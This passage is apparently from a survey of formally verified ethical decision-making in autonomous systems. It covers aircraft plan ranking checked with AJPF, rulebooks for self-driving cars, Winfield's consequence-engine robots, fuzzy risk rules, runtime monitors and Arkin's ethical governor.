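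The remaining scenario involves an intruder aircraft approaching head-on. The Rules of the Air say to turn right, but the intruder is still on a collision course afterwards. The planner offers three plans:

- turn left, which breaks the rule about turning right (rank 2)
- make an emergency landing, which risks breaking the 500-feet rule (2), hitting objects on the ground (3) and hitting an aircraft (4)
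- return to base, which risks hitting an aircraft (4)

The agent turns left, but the intruder matches this turn too, so the agent chooses between the other two plans. They tie at rank 4, but returning to base is better at rank 3, so the agent chooses it.

### What the model checker proved

Dennis and colleagues used the AJPF model checker on the intruder scenario. They let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so that AJPF examined every order in which the plans could fail or succeed. In the properties below, φ₁ is the rule about turning right, φ₂ the 500-feet rule, φ₃ a collision with objects on the ground, and φ₄ a collision with an aircraft.

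- □( B(concern(φ₁)) ⇒ B(others_violate(φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, φ₄)) )
- □( B(concern(φ₂)) ⇒ B(others_violate(φ₂, φ₃, φ₄)) )
- □( B(concern(φ₃)) ⇒ B(others_violate(φ₃, φ₄)) )
- □( B(concern(φ₄)) ⇒ B(others_violate(φ₄)) )

The belief concern(φ) is true when the selected plan risks violating φ. The belief others_violate is true when every plan the agent has not yet tried violates at least one of the listed concerns. The last property therefore means that the agent risks hitting an aircraft only when all its untried plans carry that risk. AJPF proved each property in 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer, after exploring 54 states of the model.

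These four properties don't cover every choice in the scenario. Suppose the left turn failed and a faulty agent then chose the emergency landing over returning to base. Both plans risk hitting an aircraft, so for each concern the emergency landing violates, returning to base violates one at least as bad. All four properties would still hold, even though the agent had broken the tie wrongly. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always picks the most ethical plan.

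A more general test doesn't specify what the plans are, only which concerns each one violates. Dennis describes using AJPF to try every combination of violated concerns and confirm that the agent always makes the least unethical choice. With three plans and four concerns, there are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 combinations. Passing this test is better evidence that the selection mechanism works than success in one scenario, because the result doesn't depend on which plans a researcher thought of.

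Dennis and colleagues called their 2013 results preliminary and left open how well the approach scales. They also had to give the agent extra beliefs, such as concern(φ), only so that the properties being verified could refer to them. They considered this undesirable because additions made for verification can change how the program runs.

The agent's choice is the most ethical one available only "to the best of its beliefs", as Dennis and colleagues put it in 2016, and those beliefs include the planner's labels. If the planner fails to detect a cyclist on the seemingly empty road, it will not label that site as a risk to people, and the agent will land there while complying with its policy. The agent will also apply the wrong policy if it is mistaken about its phase of flight. Finally, the proof covers only the plans that the planner returned, so it does not rule out a safe field that the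 planner never found.

### What a rank leaves out

The labels record whether a plan risks violating a concern, but not how likely or serious the violation would be. Suppose landing at one site has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a person, and landing at the other is certain to cut off a town's electricity. The aircraft cuts off the electricity, because hitting a person is a rank 5 violation. The planner could avoid this by leaving out very small risks, but it would then need a threshold, and whoever chose it would be making an important ethical decision that is not in the ethical policy.

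The ranking doesn't take into account the number of people. Landing in a field with one person in it and landing in a crowded stadium each violate the concern about people once, so they tie at rank 5 and violations at a lower rank decide the choice. If the approach to the field broke the 500-feet rule and the approach to the stadium did not, the agent would choose the stadium.

A designer can reduce these problems by splitting a concern. For example, "probably hitting many people" could rank higher than "possibly hitting one person", and the existing proof technique would still work. But every split adds an entry to the policy that someone has to rank against all the others. Dennis and Fisher wrote in 2018 that nobody yet understood how far such concerns need labels for severity and uncertainty, and called this a practical and a philosophical challenge.

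The method also needs a total order, in which every concern ranks above, below or level with every other. Dennis and colleagues point out that overlapping contexts can break this requirement. Suppose an aircraft is landing while avoiding an intruder, and the landing and avoidance policies each give rank 2 to a different concern. The ranks come from separate lists, so they don't show which violation is worse. The 2013 prototype avoids the problem by assuming that the aircraft is in only one context at a time, and that its designers know all the contexts in advance.

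### Fuzzy levels of risk

Fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, can represent degrees of harm. A fuzzy set assigns each thing a degree of membership between 0 and 1. For example, a landing site 80 metres from the nearest person might belong to "near people" to degree 0.3 and to "far from people" to degree 0.7.

*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) uses fuzzy sets to base ethical decisions on levels of risk. One module converts the ethically relevant facts of a case into degrees of membership in these sets. It then applies rules written by experts, such as "if the site is near people and the speed is high, then the risk is high". Each rule counts to the extent that its conditions are true, and the module combines the results into a single risk level. A second set of rules chooses an action based on the risk level, the original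 facts or both. Each rule also has a certainty factor, a number between 0 and 1 that represents how strongly the experts believe it.

For verification, Dyoub and Lisi translate the rules into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places through transitions. Here each place stands for a statement and each transition for a rule. By constructing a graph of everything the net can reach, they look for four structural faults:

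- Incompleteness: a rule has a condition that nothing can establish, or a conclusion that nothing uses.
- Inconsistency: rules lead to opposite conclusions from the same conditions.
- Circularity: rules depend on one another in a loop.
- Redundancy: a rule adds nothing to the others.

An inconsistency can involve several rules. Suppose that under one rule, the robot infers a high risk when a patient is distressed and alone. Under a second, it must call a nurse if the risk is high and a nurse is on duty. Under a third, it must not call if the patient is distressed and alone and a nurse is on duty. The third rule contradicts the first two together, but not either one alone.

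The fuzzy model can distinguish a slight risk from a serious one, which the aircraft's labels cannot. Whether it handles probability is less clear. A degree of 0.3 for "near people" describes how well the word "near" fits, not a 30% chance of hitting someone. The structural checks also prove much less than AJPF did for Ethan. A set of rules could be complete, consistent and free of loops and still direct the aircraft to the most dangerous site. Finding that fault would require checking a property about which action the system selects.

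### Rulebooks for road vehicles

Self-driving cars face the same problem more often than aircraft, because ordinary traffic regularly makes it impossible to obey every rule at once. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method the company nuTonomy used for its cars. The method measures how badly a car breaks each rule and does not require all the rules to be placed in a single ranking.

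A rule is a function r that gives each possible course of events x, including the movements of everyone else on the road, a number r(x) ≥ 0, where 0 means full compliance. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, Censi and colleagues prefer to measure how long the car is above the limit, or to multiply this time by the largest excess. A designer could instead use 1 for any speeding and 0 for none, but then a car that had to speed briefly could not reduce r(x) by slowing down again. For collisions, their example is the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, which increases with impact speed and can increase with the number of people hit.

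A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities. Some pairs of rules may have no priority between them, in which case they are incomparable. Wongpiromsarn, one of the paper's authors, later gave the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if:

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-priority rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

In other words, x may be worse than y on a rule only if it is better on a more important one. When all the rules are strictly ordered, this becomes a lexicographic comparison. The aircraft's plan order is therefore a special case. It has one rule for each rank, and the rule's value is the number of concerns of that rank that the plan risks violating.

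### Passing a cyclist

Suppose a car comes up behind a slow cyclist on a road with a solid centre line, and the opposite lane is clear. It can wait behind the cyclist, squeeze past inside its lane, or cross the line to leave more room. Three rules are relevant. Clearance measures how far the gap falls short of 1.5 metres, lane keeping measures how far the car goes over the line, and delay measures the seconds lost. These figures are invented for illustration:

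| Option | Clearance shortfall | Distance over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind | 0 m | 0 m | 20 s |
| Squeeze past | 0.8 m | 0 m | 0 s |
| Cross the line | 0 m | 0.8 m | 0 s |

There are six ways to order three rules, and each option wins under two of them.

| Priorities, most important first | Best option |
|---|---|
| clearance, lane keeping, delay | wait behind |
| lane keeping, clearance, delay | wait behind |
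| clearance, delay, lane keeping | cross the line |
| delay, clearance, lane keeping | cross the line |
| lane keeping, delay, clearance | squeeze past |
| delay, lane keeping, clearance | squeeze past |

The car crosses the line only if both the cyclist's clearance and delay rank above lane keeping. If delay ranks last, the car waits. If delay ranks above lane keeping, even one second of it would justify crossing, because in a lexicographic order any difference on a higher rule, however small, outweighs the rules below it. The designer could make the order less sensitive by counting only delays of more than, say, ten seconds.

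If the designer ranks delay first and leaves the other two rules incomparable, both ways of passing rank above waiting, but neither ranks above the other, so the planner may choose either. Censi and colleagues consider this freedom an advantage because a specification should leave out details that nobody cares about. But when the choice affects a cyclist, somebody should have set the priority.

Censi and colleagues tested a similar choice with the planner for nuTonomy's research car, using a stationary vehicle in place of a cyclist and changing only the order of the two rules. The planned path crossed the lane boundary when clearance had priority, but stayed in the lane and passed too close to the vehicle when lane keeping did.

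In their other test, changing the priorities changed which available plan was best under the rulebook. The researchers gave the planner false data in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second with limited braking, so it could not stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave the car more distance to brake and so a slower impact. The researchers then made it a higher priority to avoid collisions for which the car would be at fault than those caused by someone else. The planner now stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving against the traffic, which made the impact faster but meant the car was not at fault.

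### Planning with the fewest violations

A car using a rulebook has to find good paths as well as compare them. Minimum-violation planning looks for the path that breaks the rules least when no path obeys them all. In the graph-based version that Censi and colleagues describe, developers first settle the remaining priorities so that the rules have a total order, and the planner then searches a network of possible movements.

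*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) sorts the rules into classes of equal priority and puts the classes in a total order, so that any two paths can be compared. If the most important violations of two paths belong to the same class, the path with the smaller maximum violation in that class is better.

Settling priorities in stages need not undo earlier decisions. Censi and colleagues prove that three operations preserve every strict preference that a rulebook already implies: adding a priority between two rules that had none, merging rules of equal priority in a suitable way, and adding a new rule below all the others. A regulator could therefore set the most important priorities and leave manufacturers to fill in the rest. Adding a rule anywhere else may reverse an earlier preference.

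At the time, nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen priority groups, including rules for rare cases, such as not scaring farm animals. They thought human safety had to come first but considered the order of the other groups open to discussion. They argued that national or global regulation, rather than engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after public debate.

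### Rulebooks with probabilities

The original rulebooks compare complete courses of events, but a car has to choose before it knows what other people will do. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, extends them to this situation. For each path τ and rule r, the possible reactions of other road users give a range of violations with probabilities. A risk measure ρ turns this range into one number, such as the average or the worst case. The designer also sets a tolerance γ, and the new rule counts only the risk above it:

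r_risk(τ) = max(ρ(r_τ) − γ, 0)

Here r_τ is the uncertain violation of r if the car follows τ. The rulebook compares paths by these values, with the same priorities as before.

Wongpiromsarn works through an example with invented probabilities. A car is travelling at 15 metres per second, with pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. One of them might step into the road, and is more likely to if the car slows down, because slowing can look like an invitation to cross. The most important rule is to avoid hitting pedestrians, and the severity of a violation is the square of the speed at impact. Lane keeping comes next, followed by traffic flow and passenger comfort, which are not ranked against each other.

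| Path | Chance of hitting a pedestrian | Speed at impact, squared | Average violation | Lesser rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | none |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | traffic flow |
| Brake hard | 0 | no impact | 0 | traffic flow, comfort |
| Move 1 m sideways | 0 | no impact | 0 | lane keeping |

If the designer tolerates a 0.1% chance of a collision, keeping the same speed is best because it breaks no other rule. If the designer tolerates no chance at all, the car should brake hard, since lane keeping matters more than traffic flow and comfort. Moving sideways becomes the best path if the lane-keeping rule tolerates a deviation of 1 metre.

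Gentle braking can also be chosen, for example when the risk measure is the worst case and the tolerance lies between 175 and 225. Keeping the same speed then exceeds the tolerance. Gentle braking does not, and it causes less disruption than braking hard. Of the four paths, it is the most likely to hit a pedestrian, but the worst case ignores probability, so even a tenfold increase in the chance of a collision does not change the result. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no path is best under every choice of risk measure and tolerance. A regulator who specified only the priorities would therefore leave much of the car's behaviour undecided.

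Wongpiromsarn also proves a counterpart to the property that AJPF checked for the aircraft. A path is optimal if no other path is strictly better. If an alternative has a lower value than an optimal path on some rule, the optimal path has some chance of doing better than the alternative on another rule that is not lower in priority. The proof assumes only that the risk measure never assigns lower risk to larger violations. This guarantee is weaker than the one for the aircraft when some rules are incomparable. For example, if the rulebook set no priority between harm to animals and damage to property, less damage to property could justify greater harm to animals.

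This theorem is about the ranking, whereas AJPF checked the program that made the choice. A car's planner might therefore still fail to find the optimal path. The existing algorithms for rulebooks require risk to be measured as an average and violations to add up from one stretch of road to the next. Time spent speeding adds up this way, but that time multiplied by the largest excess over the limit does not.

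The result of the example also depends on which rules are included. Wongpiromsarn took the idea from an incident in Romania, in which a Tesla swerved into the opposite lane to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road, and collided with an oncoming car. None of the four rules covers a collision with another vehicle. With a tolerance of 1 metre for lane keeping and none for hitting pedestrians, moving sideways would rank as the best path whether or not another car was coming.

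## Robots that predict the consequences of their actions

In the aircraft scenarios, the researchers wrote the risk labels on each plan by hand. A robot with a simulator can work out such labels itself. It tries each available action in simulation, checks who would get hurt, and compares the results. Roboticists call a component that does this a consequence engine. It is a kind of ethical governor, which examines proposed actions and blocks or ranks them by ethical rules. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, described the engine and tested it on small wheeled robots.

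### A robot, a person and a hole

Suppose a robot and a person are both heading for a hole in the ground, and only the robot knows about the hole. The robot has four possible actions. Its engine copies the current positions into a simulator that models the robot, its controller, the person and the surroundings. It then runs the simulation once for each action and scores the outcome for the robot and for the person. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision, and 10 means a fall into the hole.

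| Robot's action | Robot's score | Person's score | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | robot safe, person falls |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | robot collides with person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | robot safe, person falls |

The selection rule has two parts:

- If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, choose the actions that are safe for the robot.
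- Otherwise, choose the actions with the least dangerous outcome for the person.

Here the person's scores differ, so the robot moves ahead right and bumps into the person, at some risk to itself. If the person were well away from the hole, every score in the third column would be 0, and the robot would go left or stand still.

Winfield and colleagues note the resemblance to Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. They don't claim that an ethicist would accept such a robot as ethical.

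The engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller, which would work without it. According to an article on the robotics site Robohub, the engine only rules out actions. It can therefore rescue someone only if the candidate actions already include one that moves the robot into the person's path.

### Experiments with wheeled robots

Winfield and colleagues used e-pucks, small and fairly simple mobile robots. Robot A had the consequence engine. Robot H stood in for the human and drove straight ahead, avoiding obstacles but unable to sense the hole. The hole was a virtual square, 60 cm on each side, in an arena of 220 by 180 cm. A's onboard computer was too weak to run the simulator, so a laptop ran it over WiFi, and an overhead tracking system supplied each robot's position.

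The engine started a new round of predictions every half second. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so each round could cover 300 seconds of simulated movement. That was enough to look 10 seconds ahead for about 30 actions, and the researchers used a grid of 6 by 5 points to which A could move. To choose among so many points, the program used a numerical score instead of the two-part rule. One term drew A towards its goal, and a stronger term drew it towards any robot in danger.

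When robot A was alone, it avoided the hole in every run. In every run with one H-robot heading for the hole, A left its route and drove towards H, which triggered H's obstacle avoidance and made H turn away.

The researchers then added a second H-robot, so that both were heading for the hole from the same distance. Winfield (2014) gives the results of the 33 runs in a blog post:

| H-robots rescued | Runs | Share |
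|---|---|---|
| both | 3 | 9% |
| one | 16 | 48% |
| neither | 14 | 42% |

A rescued at least one H-robot in about 58% of runs. In the 14 failures, it had enough time to save one, but it would start towards one H-robot, turn half a second later towards the other, and reach neither. The successes depended on chance, because small differences in starting time and position sometimes made one H-robot's danger show up first, and A went to that one.

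Winfield and colleagues gave A no rule for choosing between the two because they thought ethicists, rather than engineers, should choose it. A commenter on the blog post pointed out that in Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, a robot facing two equal harms picks one at random and sticks to its choice. This would stop the dithering without ranking one person above the other.

However, the engine's lack of memory is also useful. A predicts that H will keep moving in a straight line at the same speed, which is never quite true, and starting over every half second corrects the resulting errors. A robot that committed to rescuing one person would still need to keep updating its prediction of where that person was going.

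The H-robots were also easier to rescue than people would be, because their simple program reliably turned them away from obstacles. A person might step around A and carry on towards the hole.

### The engine as two formal rules

The e-puck program was hard to verify because it mixed ethical scores with ordinary navigation. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) therefore rewrote the engine as a separate component in a small language of their own, so they could check it with the model checker AJPF. Two operational rules, which specify the steps a program can take, define everything the engine does.

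*Model Applicable Actions* sends each available action to the simulator and attaches the predicted outcomes to it, such as "human in hole". *Evaluating Outcomes* then filters the actions and stores the remaining ones as the most ethical.

The filter goes through the actors in order of priority, here humans and then robots. Let harm(h, a) be the sum of the severity scores of all the outcomes that action a has for actor h. From a set of actions A, the filter keeps

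best(h, A) = { a ∈ A : harm(h, a) ≤ harm(h, a′) for every a′ ∈ A }

It applies this first to humans and then, among the remaining actions, to robots. The complete choice is best(robot, best(human, A)).

In an invented example, two people are approaching the hole and the robot has three options. The engine adds up the harm to both people because they belong to the same actor type, "human".

| Action | Outcomes for the people | Harm to humans | Outcomes for the robot | Harm to robot |
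|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | both fall | 10 + 10 = 20 | none | 0 |
| Block one person from the side | one collides, one falls | 4 + 10 = 14 | collides | 4 |
| Block one person at the edge | one collides, one falls | 4 + 10 = 14 | collides and falls | 4 + 10 = 14 |

The lowest harm to humans is 14, so the filter removes standing still. Of the other two actions, blocking from the side does less harm to the robot, so the robot chooses it. The two-part rule from 2014 would have stopped after comparing the outcomes for humans, which would have allowed the robot to block at the edge and wreck itself for no benefit.

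Adding up the scores can also lead to bad choices. Bumping into three people scores 12 and letting one person fall scores 10, so an engine with these scores would let the person fall. The aircraft's rank-by-rank comparison rules out such trade-offs. A designer could make them much rarer in this engine by giving a fall a score of 100.

### Checking the robot on a grid

AJPF needs a finite number of states, so Dennis and colleagues replaced the arena with a grid of 5 by 5 squares with a hole in the centre. The robot and two humans started in a column along one side. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The simulator worked out which squares lay on the robot's straight path, and reported a collision if the path crossed a human or a fall if it crossed the hole. It also reported that any human next to the hole would fall.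 Among the actions that passed the ethical filter, the robot took the one that brought it closest to its goal.

AJPF proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fell, because a human sometimes fell when the hole lay directly between them and the robot, which could not cross it.

Dennis and colleagues therefore looked for a weaker property that the robot could satisfy. They added signals that recorded when a human was in danger and when the robot had a safe path to that human, without changing the robot's behaviour. AJPF then proved that whenever the robot believes human 1 is in danger and that it has a safe path to human 1, it never later believes that human 1 has fallen. It proved the same for human 2.

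Both properties hold, which is surprising because the robot should have to abandon one human if both move towards the hole at once. But the robot's first move was always to the far corner, the safe square closest to its goal, because no human could be in danger until at least one had moved. From that corner, the hole blocked the way to human 2 whenever both humans were in danger, so the robot never had a safe path to both, and the property for human 2 required nothing of the robot in those cases.

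To find out how often the humans fell, the researchers exported the model to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. PRISM takes a model in which each possible step has a probability and calculates how likely an outcome is across all runs. Human 1 never fell, while Human 2 fell with probability 0.71875, or 23/32.

These figures are very different from the e-puck results:

| | e-puck runs | Grid model |
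|---|---|---|
| At least one human safe | 58% | 100% |
| Both humans safe | 9% | 28% |

Dennis and colleagues mainly blame the crudeness of the grid. The robot could reach any square in one step, so it couldn't lose time by dithering between directions, as the e-puck did. The humans in the grid also moved or waited at random, while the H-robots drove steadily towards the hole, with only small variations in starting time and direction. PRISM's result is exact for the grid but would be a poor estimate of the risk in the arena.

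### Checking the engine on its own

Dennis and colleagues also removed the grid and tested the engine alone. They gave it four abstract actions. Each could have any combination of four outcomes: human in hole, robot in hole, human in collision and robot in collision. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 16⁴ = 65,536 altogether, and AJPF explored them all. Among the properties it proved were:

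- If the selected action puts a human in the hole, so does every other action.
- If the selected action puts the robot in the hole, every other action puts a human in the hole, puts the robot in the hole or involves a human in a collision.

These results don't depend on how anybody moves, so they would apply to the engine in any robot that gave it outcomes of this form. But they don't cover every mistake. If two actions both involve a human in a collision, and one also drops the robot in the hole, a faulty engine could choose the worse action and still satisfy both properties. The test also recorded at most one collision outcome for humans per action, so it could not show that bumping three people scores worse than letting one fall.

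### An ethical layer for humanoid robots

The next robots were NAOs, small humanoids that can walk and talk. In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) gave one NAO a separate ethical layer and used a second NAO to play the human. The layer considered only a few options at a time, partly because research on human reasoning suggests that people consider no more than two or three. It combined the predictions for each option into a single desirability score. In four experiments with simple scenarios, the robot kept the "human" from harm. However, Dennis and Fisher pointed out in 2018 that some of the ethics was hidden in the robot's ordinary controller, because that controller had to propose the rescues.

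In 2019, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, moved this job into the ethical layer and replaced the single score with explicit rules. Their layer works as follows:

1. The controller proposes tasks, such as walking to a particular object.
2. A simulation module predicts the paths of the robot and the human for each task.
3. If every task would leave the human too close to danger, a planner proposes three places to intercept them. One is the earliest point on the human's path that the robot can reach in time, and the others are equally spaced further along.
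4. The simulation module tests these new tasks as well.
5. A decision module, written as a BDI agent, compares all the tasks and selects the best.

The planner's method for picking these points suits only this kind of scenario. Bremner and colleagues suggest that machine learning could find better interventions more generally.

### Asimov's laws as a test code

Bremner and colleagues used Asimov's three laws as the decision module's code of ethics. The first law requires the robot to protect humans, the second to obey human orders unless this conflicts with the first, and the third to protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two. The researchers chose the laws because they are simple and well known, and did not recommend them for real robots. One recognised weakness is that the laws cannot settle a conflict within a single law, as when two people are in danger and the robot can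 save only one.

The module compares tasks using one distance for each law: how far the human stays from danger, how close the robot gets to the place it was told to go, and how far the robot stays from danger. It moves on to the next law only if two tasks tie. If they tie on all three and the human is far from danger, the module selects the task that gives the robot more time to wait at the interception point, which leaves a margin for bad predictions. If the human is close to danger instead, it selects the task with the shorter walk, because a walking NAO may fall over.

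Each law also has a threshold, and all distances above it count as equal. Suppose the threshold for the human is 1.5 metres. Tasks that leave the human 1.6 and 2.4 metres from danger then tie on the first law, but one that leaves the human at 1.4 metres loses to both. This prevents small measurement errors from changing the robot's behaviour. It also makes setting the thresholds partly an ethical decision. Bremner and colleagues note that a higher threshold for the robot's own distance from danger could make it more likely to protect itself.

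### Five experiments and a black box

The experiments used a 3 by 2.5 metre arena with a dangerous object A and a safe object B. The ethical robot walked at about 4 cm per second, twice as fast as the robot that played the human, and it reconsidered its choice about once a second.

| Experiment | "Human" | Ethical robot's instructions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | stands still | go to A, its own objective | goes to B instead |
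| Obedience | stands still | go to A, ordered by the human | goes to A |
| Save the human | walks towards A | go to B, its own objective | intercepts the human, then goes to B |
| Save and obey | walks towards A | go to A, ordered by the human | intercepts the human, then goes to A |
| Save, with the extra rules | walks towards A | go to B, its own objective | intercepts the human later, then goes to B |

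In the third experiment, two of the three interception points kept the human far enough from danger, and the robot chose the earlier one because it was safer for the robot. The simulator had misjudged the walking times, so the robot met the human from the side instead of on the path, but this was enough to make the human stop. With the extra rules, the robot chose the later point because it would have longer to wait there. It met the human on the path, though closer to the danger. For this run, the researchers also reduced the danger thresholds from 1.5 metres to 1 metre to fit the small arena.

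Bremner and colleagues report one demonstration of each experiment and describe it as representative of several trials. They give no success rates, so the results show that the layer can produce the intended behaviour but not how reliably. They also never put two humans in danger at once, the situation in which the e-puck failed most often.

The layer also contained a recorder like the ones in aircraft, called an "ethical black box", which Winfield and Marina Jirotka had proposed in 2017. It stored time-stamped records of the positions of the robots and objects, the tasks, their scores, the agent's beliefs and the rules it applied. The researchers took their accounts of the robot's decisions directly from these logs.

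If a robot failed to save someone, investigators could use such a log to find out whether the simulator made a bad prediction, the planner offered no useful task, or the decision module chose badly. Bremner and colleagues argue that outsiders should have access to this data. Some partly autonomous vehicles already had recorders, but the manufacturers let only their own experts see the contents.

### Checking every ranking of the tasks

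To verify the decision module, Bremner and colleagues ignored the distances and checked every way in which the tasks could compare. For each pair of tasks and each law, either one task is better, the other is better, or they tie. Write t₂ ≺ t₁ for "t₂ is better than t₁", with a subscript for the distance compared. For the selected task t₁ and any other task t₂, the three laws become:

- First law: ¬(t₂ ≺human t₁)
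- Second law: (t₂ ≺order t₁) ⇒ (t₁ ≺human t₂)
- Third law: (t₂ ≺robot t₁) ⇒ (t₁ ≺human t₂) ∨ (t₁ ≺order t₂)

The first property requires that no other task be better for the human than the selected one. Under the second, any task that obeys the order better must be worse for the human. Under the third, any task that is safer for the robot must be worse for the human or obey the order less well. The formulas given here follow the paper's explanations, because the printed formulas for the first and third laws don't match those explanations. Together, the three properties require the selected task to be the best under the laws, but they don't cover the extra rules about waiting and walking.

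With two tasks, AJPF verified each property in 43 to 52 seconds, using a model with 1,192 states. With three tasks, there are three pairs to compare instead of one, and the researchers stopped the check after a week because the model had become too large.

Some of the cases in that check were impossible. For example, task 1 could be better than task 2, task 2 better than task 3, and task 3 better than task 1, a loop that real distances can't form. The module selects nothing in such a loop, and AJPF quickly reported this as a counterexample to the claim that the robot always ends up with a task. When the researchers excluded these cases, AJPF verified the three laws for three tasks in 64 to 76 hours, with about 1.7 million states, and confirmed that the robot always selects a task.

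Bremner and colleagues argue that model checking with three tasks is enough because the planner generates three. But in their rescue experiments, the module compared five: going to A, to B and to each of the three interception points. Model checking therefore did not cover the choice the robot made.

A short proof by hand can fill part of this gap. The module selects a task only if it beats every other task under the ordered laws, so the three properties hold for every pair, however many tasks there are. But this proof covers only the rule as written, and the Python program could still contain a mistake.

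AJPF checked a Java model of the decision module, not the Python program itself. The researchers built a tool that automatically translated the module into this model. For full assurance, they recommend a model checker that works directly on Python. They believe the NAO is the first formally verified ethical robot, "in a simple laboratory test scenario", but the proof covers only the decision module, not the simulator, the planner or the thresholds. As Dennis and Fisher later stressed, the proof also doesn't show that anybody wants a robot to follow Asimov's laws.

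### Short horizons and imperfect simulators

Dennis and colleagues acknowledged that their 2015 engine looks only one action ahead, so it can't detect when a harmless action will lead to a situation where every remaining option is bad. On the grid, for example, the engine allowed a move to the far corner because it hurt nobody, but the move left human 2 out of reach behind the hole. An engine that looked two moves ahead might have rejected it.

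The NAO's layer predicts further ahead because each of its tasks is a complete walk to a destination. It also reconsiders its choice every second, which can correct a bad prediction, but the correction may come too late if the robot has already walked to the wrong side of the hole. Evaluating whole plans, as Lindner and colleagues do, would deal with the problem more directly but would take much more computation.

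The quality of the choice also depends on the simulator. In the NAO's simulator, a person walks in a straight line to an object, doesn't know which objects are dangerous, and stops when the robot comes within half a metre. The robot therefore couldn't distinguish an engineer walking over to repair a dangerous machine from somebody in need of rescue. Bremner and colleagues accept that realistic settings would need better models of how people make decisions. In an earlier paper, Vanderelst and Winfield argued that the model of the human only has to match the robot's complexity and area of use. They give the example of a shopping assistant that predicts when to approach a customer.

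Even an accurate simulator would predict only some of what matters ethically. Dennis and Fisher argue that simulating movement works for physical safety but not for threats to people's autonomy, and probably not for the privacy of a small group such as a family. In their example, a robot that helps a smoker at home might check that the smoker understands the risks, but should let them smoke if they do. To check this, the robot has to question the person rather than predict where they will go. According to a reply quoted on Robohub, the e-puck attends to one kind of moral consideration but does not necessarily choose the right action all things considered.

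These robots are early laboratory work, and their designers don't suggest that the technology is ready for use. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) still used the e-puck and NAO experiments as his examples. He wrote that no ethical robots existed in the real world and that none seemed likely for some years. The rehabilitation robot that De Sanctis and colleagues described in 2026 uses written SLEEC rules instead of comparing simulated outcomes.

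## Enforcing ethical rules while the system runs

Runtime enforcement means observing a running system and changing its behaviour when it would otherwise break a rule. A proof completed before a robot enters service covers the program, rules and surroundings that its authors modelled, but any of these may change afterwards. A care home may rewrite its rules, a robot may move to a ward with different patients, or a supplier may install a planner that nobody can analyse.

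Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, argues that checks before deployment are not enough for agents that learn, because such agents may form goals and plans that nobody foresaw. She argues the same about open systems, where agents built by different people can join or leave at any time. She recommends keeping the earlier checks and adding lightweight ones during operation. Both kinds examine only the behaviour that a designer has chosen to check, and she quotes the view that specifying what to monitor is the biggest obstacle to using runtime checks.

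### Reporting, vetoing and substituting

Runtime components differ in what they can do about a violation. If a care robot is about to open the curtains while the resident is undressed, a monitor warns a nurse or records the event, but the curtains still open. A governor with a veto keeps them closed. An enforcer can substitute another action, such as keeping the curtains closed and explaining why. Shields around learned policies also block or replace actions.

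Costantini's agents check their own behavior as they run. The designer specifies which events trigger a check, what property should then hold and for how long, and how to repair a failure. For example, when a nurse orders medicine from a delivery robot, the robot might check that the medicine arrives within ten minutes and message the nurse if it doesn't. A repair can also replace part of the agent's own program.

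### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known veto in military robotics is the ethical governor, which sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It was one component of a three-part project that Arkin proposed in 2006 to the U.S. Army Research Office, which funded the work for three years. Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the Defense Department intended to use the resulting software.

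The governor works with two sets of constraints, prohibitions and obligations. Both come from the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when a force may fight, and prohibitions also come from the laws of war. Each constraint has a logical form and a plain description for the operator. For example, a prohibition on attacking cultural property applies when the aircraft has identified a target near a cultural landmark.

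When the aircraft's controller proposes an attack, the governor goes through these steps:

1. It turns sensor and mission data into logical statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark".
2. It checks the prohibitions and suppresses the attack if any of them applies.
3. It checks the obligations and suppresses the attack if none of them applies.
4. It searches for a way to carry out the attack that breaks no prohibition and does the least collateral damage. If the damage would still be too great for the importance of the target, it suppresses the attack.

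With F₁ to Fₘ for the prohibitions and G₁ to Gₙ for the obligations, the second and third steps let an attack through only if

¬F₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Fₘ ∧ (G₁ ∨ … ∨ Gₙ)

After suppressing an attack, the governor reports the reason and the aircraft resumes its mission.

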